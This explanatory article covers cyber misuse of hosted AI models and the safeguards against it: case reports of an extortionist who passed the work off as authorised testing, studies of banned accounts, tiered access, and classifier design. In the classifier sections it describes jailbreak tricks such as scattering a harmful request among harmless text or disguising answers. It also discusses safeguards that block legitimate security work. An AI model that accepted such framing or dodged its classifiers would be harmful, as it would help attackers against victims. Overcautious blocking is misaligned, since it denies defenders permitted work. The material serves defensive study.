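# Testing AI safeguards against use by cybercriminals

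## How criminals use AI models and what safeguards are meant to stop

Large language models are AI systems that produce text and computer code in response to written instructions. Several companies sell access to them, mostly for ordinary work. The skills that let a model repair a firm's software also let it write malicious software (malware), search a network for weak points or draft a ransom note, so the companies add safeguards, which are measures meant to keep a deployed model from helping with prohibited acts. Testers attack these safeguards and assess which prohibited requests still succeed.

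Much of the public record on criminal use comes from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic sees the misuse directly, but it has a commercial interest in how its defences look, and outsiders cannot inspect most of the conversations behind its reports.

### How people reach a model, and where the developer can step in

A hosted model runs on servers that the developer controls. Its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves, stay on those servers. People can use the model through a chat window on a website or in an app, and a customer's software can send it requests through a programming interface (API). A coding agent can also take actions. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, runs in the terminal, where programmers type commands, and can read files, run programs, look at the results and choose the next step. An agentic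 task is work that a model carries out over many steps with tools like these.

The agent's commands run on the user's machine, but the hosted model chooses each one. An intruder who uses Claude Code to attack a victim's network therefore relies on Anthropic's servers for every decision the model makes, and the company can read and stop the traffic there. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its published report on the two models' abilities, risks and safeguards, describes how this works. A small detector monitors the model's internal signals on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate AI system, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests, and they can ban an account afterwards.

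The developer, though, sees only the conversation, not who owns the network under attack or whether the user has permission to be there. A request to scan a company's servers for weaknesses may read the same whether it comes from the company's own security staff or from a thief. Security people call such work dual use because it helps both attackers and defenders, and this is the main reason developers cannot simply block everything that looks like hacking.

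A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. Some jailbreaks unblock only one task, while a universal jailbreak unblocks most or all tasks of a prohibited kind. Developers try to find jailbreaks before criminals do by using red teams, which are people or programs that attack a system with its owner's permission.

How much a jailbreak matters depends on uplift, meaning what the model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) examines uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. Uplift is hard to measure in real attacks because nobody observes the attack that the same criminal would have carried out without AI. Case reports can show that a criminal used a model, but how much the model added is usually an estimate.

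### Two criminal cases from 2025

The best-documented early case is an extortion campaign that Anthropic labelled GTG-2002. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025), one criminal used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations within about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access points for vulnerable systems, gave live help during the break-ins, disguised the attacker's tools from antivirus software and sorted the stolen records. It then analysed the victims' finances to set ransoms, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, and wrote the ransom notes. The attacker threatened to publish the stolen data instead of locking the victims' files, the traditional method of extortion.

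The operator had passed the work off as authorised security testing, a clear example of the dual-use problem. Anthropic banned the accounts and began to build a classifier (an AI system that reads conversations and decides whether to block them) for this type of activity. The scale is uncertain because the company described the 17 organisations as "potentially" affected and gave no figure for ransoms paid.

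The other case concerns ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware that AI had generated. This seller relied on AI for coding skill, whereas the extortionist already had working methods, gave Claude Code written instructions about them, and used it mostly for labour.

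### The 832 accounts

Two striking cases are weak evidence of what most offenders do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest attempt to find out. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified these accounts. The 832 are the subset of banned accounts for which the researchers had enough detail to reconstruct the techniques used.

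They summarised each account's activity and, from that summary, identified the methods that the offender had used Claude for. They then matched each method to an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour that security teams use as a common vocabulary. The catalogue is organised by tactics, which are goals such as getting into a network or avoiding detection, and under each tactic it lists techniques, which are ways of reaching that goal. The matching produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics.

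Preparation dominated, and so did concealment, as the shares that Guru and colleagues report make plain:

| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences (the whole tactic) | 84.4% |
| Developing tools for an attack, chiefly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening or switching off defences | 54.9% |
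| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

Lateral movement, in the last row, means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it. Lateral movement and three other late-stage tactics (gaining higher privileges, moving data out of the network and doing the final damage) together made up 8.7% of all observations.

To compare offenders, Guru and colleagues gave each one a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the offender's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the observed or possible impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero for any factor makes the whole score zero. The researchers chose addition because a criminal who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim would score zero under multiplication, even though a developer would want to notice that person early. Because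 the factors are added, the score measures how concerning an offender is but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

Lateral movement was the strongest marker of a dangerous account. The 54 accounts that used it had an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, against 46.8 for the whole group. Stealing stored passwords and operating hidden access points on a victim's server were three to five times more common among the highest-risk offenders than in the overall population. A gap of about ten points is modest for the strongest marker, and part of it may come from the scoring itself, because the researchers say these activities carry the highest risk weight in their system.

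The traits that investigators traditionally rely on did worse. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (r = 0.28), as did the number of techniques (r = 0.27). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the same data, adds that the least skilled offenders used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Four in five offenders used Claude Code, and their risk profiles looked no different from those of offenders who used only chat or the API.

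The number of techniques an offender uses is an incomplete measure of the risk. GTG-1002, a state-sponsored espionage group that Anthropic reported in November 2025, received the maximum score of 100 although it used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The group differed in its scaffolding, the software it had built around the model so that Claude could chain the stages of an intrusion together and carry them out with little human input. The ATT&CK catalogue has no entry for this kind of automation, and a safeguard that judges each request separately would presumably miss much of it too.

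Guru and colleagues also report that the share of offenders scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second six. They concede that better detection may account for some of this rise. The underlying behaviour changed much less. Occurrences of account discovery, which usually means that the intruder is already inside, rose by 8.9%, phishing fell by 8.6%, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. A small shift in behaviour could push many accounts over a risk threshold if they were already close to it, so the direction of the trend seems better supported than its size.

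These figures cover only people whom Anthropic caught. Careful offenders who kept each request innocuous would be missing from the data, as would anyone who used another company's model. The requirement of sufficient detail skews the sample further, probably towards long sessions with a coding agent, which leave more to read than a short chat. That could explain some of Claude Code's dominance. One offender can also hold several accounts, so the number of accounts is not an exact count of people. The study is good evidence of which kinds of misuse a developer can see, and the contrasts within it are informative, but the 6.5% for lateral movement is not a valid estimate of how many cybercriminals use AI that way.

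### Who the offenders are and what they want

Profit-seeking criminals want many victims and will take whichever are easiest, so a model is most useful to them for working through many unfamiliar systems quickly and for sorting what they steal. GTG-2002 fits this description, and so do suspected affiliates of the data-theft and extortion collective ShinyHunters, whom Anthropic found using Claude in 2026.

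State groups usually have particular targets and want to stay in their systems undetected. They already have staff and money, but a model can help them work faster and hide their activity. A Russian espionage group in the 2026 report had AI agents rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it. Such groups also have the resources to keep trying after a model refuses a request, which a casual attacker may lack.

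Another group is curious novices, many of whom have no victim in mind and perhaps no plan. Guru and colleagues imagine an inexperienced user with no malicious intent who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally ends up with an attack program that can spread by itself. In that case, nearly all the capability comes from the model. Safeguards have to stop this too, but blocking the output does more good than banning the user.

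Some cases fit more than one category. North Korean operatives used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at technology companies under false pretences, with the salaries intended to fund the state's weapons programmes. This was a government operation run for money, and Anthropic assessed that the operatives seemed unable to do basic technical work without AI. Most of their requests were for ordinary web development. A filter for hacking would not flag such requests, because the evidence of fraud lies in who is asking and why.

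Safeguards that judge the content of a request therefore work better against some offenders than others. Anthropic has also concluded that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, since a lone activist can now sustain a campaign that until recently would have needed a skilled team. So a developer cannot easily tell from a conversation what type of offender it is dealing with and adjust its defences to match.

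### Why the stakes rose in 2026

In 2025, criminals used models that were, by later standards, weak at writing exploits, the hardest part of hacking. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in someone else's software to take control of it. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. A small group of vetted partners got Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, and the general public got Fable 5, which has them. The system card reports how the model performed without the safeguards on a test built around version 147 of the Firefox web browser.

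Anthropic gave Mythos 5 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had found in the browser, and asked it to turn one into a working exploit. To succeed, the exploit had to read a secret and copy it to another directory, which a web page's code should never be able to do. Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 221 of 250 trials (88.4%), with five trials per category. Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous best model for general use, did so in 8.8% of trials with the same supporting software. It often got partway but failed to finish.

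The test is easier than a real attack. The model received the crashes ready-made, the browser's maker had already fixed the flaws in the next version, and the set-up left out the sandbox, which normally confines a compromised web page. The 88.4% figure is a solid basis for comparing the two models, which were tested under equal conditions, but it does not estimate how often Mythos 5 could take over an up-to-date browser.

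The comparison also measures how much capability the safeguards hold back. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a cyber request, most of its interfaces pass the request to Opus 4.8. A member of the public who asks for an exploit should therefore get, at best, Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8%, while someone with a jailbreak that worked throughout would get Fable 5, which scored 88.4%.

That gap has widened in newer tests. When Anthropic ran the same test on Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the model succeeded in 245 of 250 trials (98.0%), while flagged requests to its public counterpart, Fable 5.1, still went to Opus 4.8. Opus 5, the successor to Opus 4.8, reached 52.4%, so lower-tier models are gaining this ability too. Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking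 behavior* (2026). That test measures finding flaws rather than exploiting them, so its percentages cannot be compared with the Firefox results.

Exploits are only one part of an intrusion. Judging by the 832 accounts, most of the danger seems to come from attackers' movement inside a network, and AI models have become capable at this too. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, Mythos 5 completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. The institute judged it able to attack small, weakly secured company networks once it has a foothold.

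Anthropic still places Mythos 5.2 in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers. The upper tier is for models that can run whole operations autonomously and develop new offensive methods as they go. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi asks what test result would have led the company to place the model in the upper tier, and notes that scores on one of Anthropic's main exploit benchmarks are now close to the maximum.

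### Models that nobody hosts

Everything above depends on traffic passing through the developer's servers. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. When someone runs such an open-weight model on their own machine, the developer receives no data, so it can't screen conversations with a classifier or ban an account. The only safeguard in the weights is the model's training to refuse, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. These users also don't appear in studies like that of Guru and colleagues.

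If a criminal can run an open-weight model instead, a block on a hosted model takes away only the hosted model's advantage over the best open-weight one. That advantage shrinks whenever somebody publishes a stronger open-weight model. Running the largest open-weight models takes expensive hardware or rented servers, and some skill to set up, which may well put off a novice but is unlikely to stop a state.

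## Deciding which cyber requests to block, and for whom

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can block requests, but it first has to decide which ones. A written policy rarely settles this. For example, OpenAI forbids dual-use cyber work done with malicious intent or without proper authorisation, but a classifier usually can't detect either from the conversation alone.

Developers therefore translate the policy into things that are visible in text. They list activities, such as writing ransomware or patching a known flaw, and decide what should happen to each. They then collect sample conversations, mark the correct outcome for each one and run the safeguards on them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers a model released that September, describes samples from real traffic, investigators' cases and synthetic exercises, with specialists checking the examples.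 The developer can then count the prohibited requests that get through and the legitimate requests that the safeguards block, which are known as false positives.

All later test results depend on this list. If the list leaves out something criminals want, the safeguards can pass every test and still allow it.

### Anthropic's four categories

When Anthropic returned Claude Fable 5 to service after a suspension in June 2026, it published a detailed four-category list of what the model's cyber classifiers should and should not block. Penetration testing, in the second row, means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

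| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware; hiding malware from antivirus software; moving stolen data off its owner's machines | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing; developing exploits; moving from one compromised machine to others | Block it for now |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems; testing encryption protocols | Allow much of it, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
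| Benign use | Fixing known flaws; analysing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow it |

The prohibited activities offer far more to attackers than to defenders. Some, like ransomware, are plainly criminal. Anthropic concedes that defenders regularly practise others, such as evading detection and moving data out of a network, but it prohibits them because they can do great harm and are so common in real attacks. The company's study of 832 banned accounts supports that choice, since evading defences and developing attack tools were among the most common uses.

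High-risk dual use includes the daily work of professional security testers, who use attackers' methods because their job is to imitate attackers. The difference lies in who is doing the work and who authorized it. Anthropic expects to block such requests until it has better ways of limiting access to people it can trust. Lateral movement, the strongest marker of a dangerous offender among the 832 accounts, is in this category rather than the prohibited one. A tester who couldn't move between machines would miss much of what a real intruder could do.

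Low-risk activities can help an attacker too, but people use them mostly for defence. Benign activities offer little or no chance of abuse. The list can put closely related activities in different categories. For example, it prohibits building or debugging malware but classes reverse engineering it (working out what it does from the finished program) as benign. These activities take much the same knowledge, but reverse engineering produces an explanation of the malware rather than working malware.

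### When finding a flaw is allowed

Both repairing software and attacking it start with searching for vulnerabilities. Anthropic decides which searches to allow based on uplift, or how much the model adds to what people could already do. Fable 5 should help find flaws that other widely available models could find, but not the very complex ones that normally take a top expert. It should not automatically turn any flaw into an exploit.

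Security specialists have long held that defenders gain more from knowing what to fix than attackers gain from the same reports, which is an argument for allowing the easier searches. And if several other models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 does little to hinder an attacker, but it takes a useful tool away from the software's owner.

This rule is easier to defend than to apply. A request to check a file for flaws looks the same whether the file contains a beginner's mistake or a flaw that only a few people in the world would notice, and the classifier may have to decide whether to block the request before anyone knows which it is. What should be blocked also changes whenever another company releases a better model, so a request that was rightly blocked in June could be pointless to block in December.

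Anthropic used a cruder test for Claude Opus 5, a less restricted model. According to SecurityWeek, Opus 5 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write, but not in binaries, the compiled files that computers run. A company has the source code of its own products, while outsiders often have only the binaries. The type of file is therefore a sign of ownership, but a rough one, because anyone can download open-source code. Anthropic may have had other reasons for the distinction.

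### Crimes that the cyber classifiers leave out

Fable 5's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware. They also do not cover general financial crime, the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, or lesser matters such as cheating in video games. Anthropic says that separate classifiers block some of these and that it does not consider others harmful, but it does not specify which are which.

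Fraud and cryptocurrency theft are large parts of cybercrime. A scammer who persuades a victim to transfer money doesn't need to break into anything, and the messages may look like ordinary correspondence. A hacking classifier would work poorly against such a scam or against the North Korean job fraud, so Anthropic had a sensible technical reason to leave fraud to other systems. Still, a good result for "cyber safeguards" is evidence only about malware and break-ins.

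### How OpenAI and Google draw the line

OpenAI's limits on exploits are roughly the same. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version of Astra does secure code review and patching but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show an attacker could use a flaw. The strictest prohibitions also look similar. In OwnYourAI's summary, OpenAI's list of harmful actions includes working malware, credential theft, data theft and destructive attacks on other people's systems.

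In deciding whether to block a search for vulnerabilities, Anthropic considers how hard the flaw is to find, while OpenAI considers the scale of the search. For users outside its access programme, OpenAI's monitors restrict large automated searches and the chaining of exploits. Scale is easier to observe than difficulty, but restricting by scale offers less protection if one well-chosen question can uncover a serious flaw.

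OpenAI also varies its limits by account. It trained Astra with a second, stricter set of limits that rules out most of the dual-use work allowed under the standard set, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it assesses as higher risk. Anthropic's four categories describe a single default for the public. OpenAI's approach lets it allow most users more, but only if it correctly identifies risky accounts. The company admits that acting against accounts is imprecise and that its automated systems may flag valuable defensive work.

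Google also keeps its most cyber-capable configurations behind a separate access tier, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a review of that release by the analyst firm Futurum Group. This tier separates trusted users from the public, but its existence doesn't show which requests Google's public models decline.

### The safety margin and what it costs

No classifier sorts requests perfectly, so the developer has to choose how suspicious a request must look before it is blocked. Anthropic sets this threshold low. Its classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and only requests that look very clearly safe get past it. The margin is wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. When Anthropic brought the model back after the suspension, it added another classifier, which it acknowledged flags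 harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Because attackers are rare among users, a classifier can flag surprisingly many legitimate sessions for each malicious one. Suppose a hypothetical service has a million sessions, of which 1 in 10,000 is malicious. Its classifier detects 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 malicious sessions and 9,999 of the 999,900 legitimate ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 flagged sessions, or about 1 in 106, are malicious.

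In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

share of flags that are true = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Improving detection hardly changes the share of flags that are true. Even with 100% detection, only about 1 in 101 would be. Reducing the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, raising the share to about 1 in 12. With so many false flags, a developer could not reasonably ban everyone who triggers the classifier. This is one argument for falling back to a weaker model, as in Fable 5, instead of refusing outright. An innocent user would still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

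According to Bansal's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards*, under 5% of sessions fell back to the weaker Opus 4.8 when Fable 5 launched. This figure includes both correct and mistaken flags, so it is not the false-positive rate. It also includes fallbacks unrelated to hacking, which certain biology requests and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model can trigger.

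The 5% figure is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about security. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the safeguards interrupted half of those, the overall rate would be only 1%, yet security staff would lose the better model in half of their security sessions. There cannot have been more false positives than fallbacks, so false positives affected at most about 1 session in 20 across all users.

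What counts as a mistake is also somewhat ambiguous. If Fable 5 refuses a request from a penetration tester who has a signed contract, it has blocked legitimate work, but the classifier has correctly applied Anthropic's categories. A developer could therefore report very few errors against its own policy while frustrating a large share of security professionals.

### Complaints from users and defenders

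Within days of Fable 5's release in June 2026, some users complained that basic questions about cancer or security had triggered its safeguards. In Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026), a reporter tested this by asking Fable 5 simple questions about cancer, including how misinformation about it spreads online, and Claude promptly switched to Opus 4.8. This was a failure of the biology safeguards, but Anthropic had tuned the cybersecurity safeguards cautiously too.

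Security practitioners had run into the same problem earlier in the year. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes how new safeguards interrupted research with Claude Code in April. Helton complains about losing speed, because AI agents help red teams do research and write proof-of-concept code much faster. Criminals get the same benefit from any model that will help them, so defenders who keep getting blocked may fall behind.

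On the day of the launch, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) raised another objection, that AI companies gain power if the best tools are available only by approval, because they then help decide which defenders can compete. For decades, that had depended mainly on talent, data and infrastructure.

In its first response, Anthropic boasted that its safeguards were so strong that many users had complained they were overly broad. Those complaints are evidence of a wide safety margin but little evidence that the safeguards resist jailbreaks, because a classifier that blocks many harmless questions can still miss a skilled attacker.

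SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic later made the classifiers on Opus 5 less restrictive and expected them to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. That figure is a forecast for a different model, so it does not show that Fable 5 improved by that much. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) still described the safeguards on its public models, including Fable 5.1, as blocking most cyber work, and said the company would work further to reduce false positives in secure coding.

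The phrase "most cyber work" is hard to reconcile with the long list of benign activities that Anthropic had published for Fable 5. Malware analysis is on that list, for example, but in October Anthropic was offering it as a benefit of verified access. Either the policy had become stricter or the classifiers were blocking a lot of work that the policy allowed, and security teams would have noticed little difference between the two.

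### Verified access for defenders

The developers mainly accommodate security professionals by checking who they are and then relaxing the safeguards on their accounts. Helton compares this to the rules that require banks to identify customers before opening an account, and says that anonymous accounts should not be able to do offensive research.

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. At first, it combined automated identity checks for individuals with more permissive models for a limited set of organisations. It has since organised the programme into levels under the name Daybreak. Anthropic began with two schemes in April. One, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos to organisations that protect critical software. By June about 200 organisations had access, including companies in power, healthcare and communications, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers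 Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The other, the Cyber Verification Program, relaxed the safeguards on the less capable Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams.

Anthropic merged the two in October and created three tiers, each with access to Mythos. The table compares them with OpenAI's two levels, using the terms in Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI's overview of Daybreak.

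| Access level | Who can apply | Main work it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
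| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work with fewer refusals on some general models, but not on Astra |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, with specialised cyber models |

The checks get stricter as the permitted work gets more dangerous. An individual who wants Defense Access needs government-issued photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access requires evidence of real testing work, such as professional certifications or accreditation. It also requires organisation-controlled devices and background checks on staff. Anthropic aims to finish these reviews within two weeks, but high demand was delaying them in early December. Anthropic and the US government jointly examine each applicant for Specialized Access.

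Anthropic's guide lists uses that stay off limits for everyone: mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious purpose. The list is shorter than the prohibited category for Fable 5, although Anthropic does not present it as complete. Cycode, a security company that joined the original verification programme, explained that approval under that programme could unlock high-risk dual use but nothing in the prohibited category. The new top tier includes research into what Anthropic calls the highest-severity techniques. Anthropic seems to be moving from banning certain methods outright to banning certain results.

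### How much the tiers change

Anthropic tested the tiers with Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, ten challenges in which a model must plan and carry out a multi-stage cyber operation. In each tier, the model attempted every challenge five times, for a total of 50 trials. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives the results. Without verified access, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the model completed the other four. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, or 68%.

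Without safeguards, the success rate was 67.6%, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). The classifiers therefore gave essentially no protection against this kind of work at the Red Team level. They still block some actions there in real time, including deploying ransomware, but otherwise safety depends on approving the right people and noticing if they misbehave.

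The clean result for unverified users confirms only that the settings do what Anthropic intended when someone asks plainly. The benchmark has just ten distinct challenges. All are openly offensive tasks, which are the easiest for a classifier to recognise, and the published results describe no attempt to disguise them.

OpenAI measured how much useful work its safeguards prevent. With the standard settings, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks requiring a proof-of-concept exploit and 7.4% of red-team tasks. With Daybreak Blue, it completed 92% and 76.9% of them, and 100% of tasks for finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. OpenAI also tested whether Blue allowed too much by giving Astra a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of them.

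These figures are encouraging for defenders, but most defenders could not use this combination. Before the launch, OpenAI had said that Blue customers would get access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities after a first round with testers. In late November they still had Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red customers got fewer refusals. The same was true of the newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The 92% therefore measures what OpenAI could unlock, while an approved Blue user who asked Astra for an exploit would have got a result closer to the 2.4%.

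### How a criminal might pass as a defender

The extortionist Anthropic labelled GTG-2002 told Claude that the work was authorised security testing. Verified access makes that claim harder to sustain, because the developer vets the account in advance and does not have to rely on what the user types during a session. A determined criminal could still apply under a false identity or a front company, take over a real defender's account, or already work for an approved organisation. The threats OpenAI plans for include compromised trusted identities and use outside an approved scope.

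Stolen accounts are the easiest of these to guard against. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, a small device that proves their identity at login, so that a stolen password is not enough. Existing users had until October 1, 2026 to comply. From December 15, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant login methods even for Defense Access, and that tier will stop accepting API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software connect to the model. Anthropic already requires customers to replace those keys every seven days, which limits how long a thief can use one.

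Insiders are harder to deal with. The North Korean operatives held real jobs at companies, and someone like them could gain legitimate access to a verified account. Background checks, limits on the number of users and data retention all reduce the risk. Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse, but some organisations with an existing exemption can take part without it. The exemption protects confidential work but leaves investigators less to examine afterwards.

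Even a perfect identity check cannot show that a customer has permission to attack a particular network on a given day. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. But the developer will still struggle to tell an honest firm's employee who goes beyond the contract from one who follows it.

### Giving defenders results without the model

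Vetting also leaves out people with good reasons to want access. Independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards by reporting flaws, can get Defense Access but not Red Team Access, even though demonstrating a flaw may require an exploit. Smaller organisations may lack the staff to secure their accounts or complete an application. OpenAI has tried to make access more affordable. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and other support for people who protect essential services.

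CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives some evidence of what defenders can do with strong models. It reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, and that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. The count is rough because it comes from 33 reports by organisations that classified their findings differently. It also lacks a comparison with weaker models, so we can't tell how many of the vulnerabilities defenders would have missed without Mythos. That number would be a better measure of what everyone else loses under the restrictions.

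Another approach is to give users a model's results without letting them instruct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest danger comes from direct access, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, submit code for Mythos to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but they can't ask Mythos for an exploit. Similarly, OpenAI lets security companies use its restricted models on behalf of clients, who don't get access themselves.

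This can reach far more defenders than individual vetting, and it removes many opportunities for a jailbreak. It works best for routine jobs with a predictable result. A penetration tester who has to improvise will still need direct access to the model. Some risk also remains, because attackers can use a list of flaws too. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns, which again raises the problem of establishing who owns the code.

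## Building the layers of protection

Once a developer has listed what to block, it must recognise those requests in live traffic, quickly enough that ordinary users hardly notice and cheaply enough to check every conversation. No single mechanism does this well. Anthropic acknowledges that none of Fable 5's safeguards is a perfect defence alone, so it combines them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth.

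When someone asks a model for help breaking into a company's network, the model may refuse. The next safeguards are a filter that monitors the model's work, then a fallback to a weaker model. The account may also be restricted and the conversation reviewed later.

### Training the model to refuse

During training, developers give the model harmful requests and reward it for declining them. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because no second system has to read the conversation.

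Most of the harm a coding agent can do comes from the commands it runs, so training it only to write refusals isn't enough. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI has added simulated working environments in which the model has to act safely as well as answer safely. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's flagship model from July 2026, refused 59%. Automated attackers had written these prompts to beat earlier GPT models, so the test was probably harder for Sol than for Astra. About one prompt in twelve still worked on Astra, though the test left out all the other safeguards.

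Refusal training is weakest when the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. The extortionist GTG-2002 made this kind of claim. A model trained to reject all such claims would also refuse honest penetration testers, who often can't prove their authorisation in a chat.

### Where the filters came from

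A determined user can sometimes talk a model out of refusing, so developers add separate systems that the user doesn't converse with. Anthropic's current filters descend from a design in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues. That design used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The second classifier read the answer as the model produced it and could stop it partway through. The researchers generated synthetic training examples from a "constitution", a written description of harmful and permissible content, so they could respond to a new threat by changing the description and generating new examples.

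This design increased the computing required by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. Neither classifier compared the answer with the question, which left a gap. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who scattered a harmful request among harmless material, or had the model word its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. These tricks tend to make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one trick and to 49% with another. These results differ enough that a better trick might reduce the model's capability much less.

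Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair of classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. Testers found serious jailbreaks about half as often per attempt as before, but they found only two against the new design, so the difference could be chance. The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair.

The researchers then reduced the computation required by having a smaller classifier screen all traffic and pass about 10% of it to a larger one. Screening all traffic accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so they replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe, a detector like the one in Fable 5.

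| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

If the 23% overhead reported in 2025 is a fair baseline, the last design adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model. The improvement in refusals is less impressive than it first looks. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The probe design also refuses slightly more than the two designs before it.

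All these figures come from filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few ordinary users ask about those, whereas programmers routinely do work that resembles hacking. The same architecture is now used for cybersecurity, but there is little reason to expect the same low refusal rate.

### How a probe works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent what the model has worked out about the text so far. A probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

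score = *w* · *a* + *b*

Here *a* is the list of activations at one token, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. A high score means the activations resemble those from harmful conversations in the training data. The model already computes the activations to answer, so the probe adds almost no delay. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one mid-sized open-weight model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

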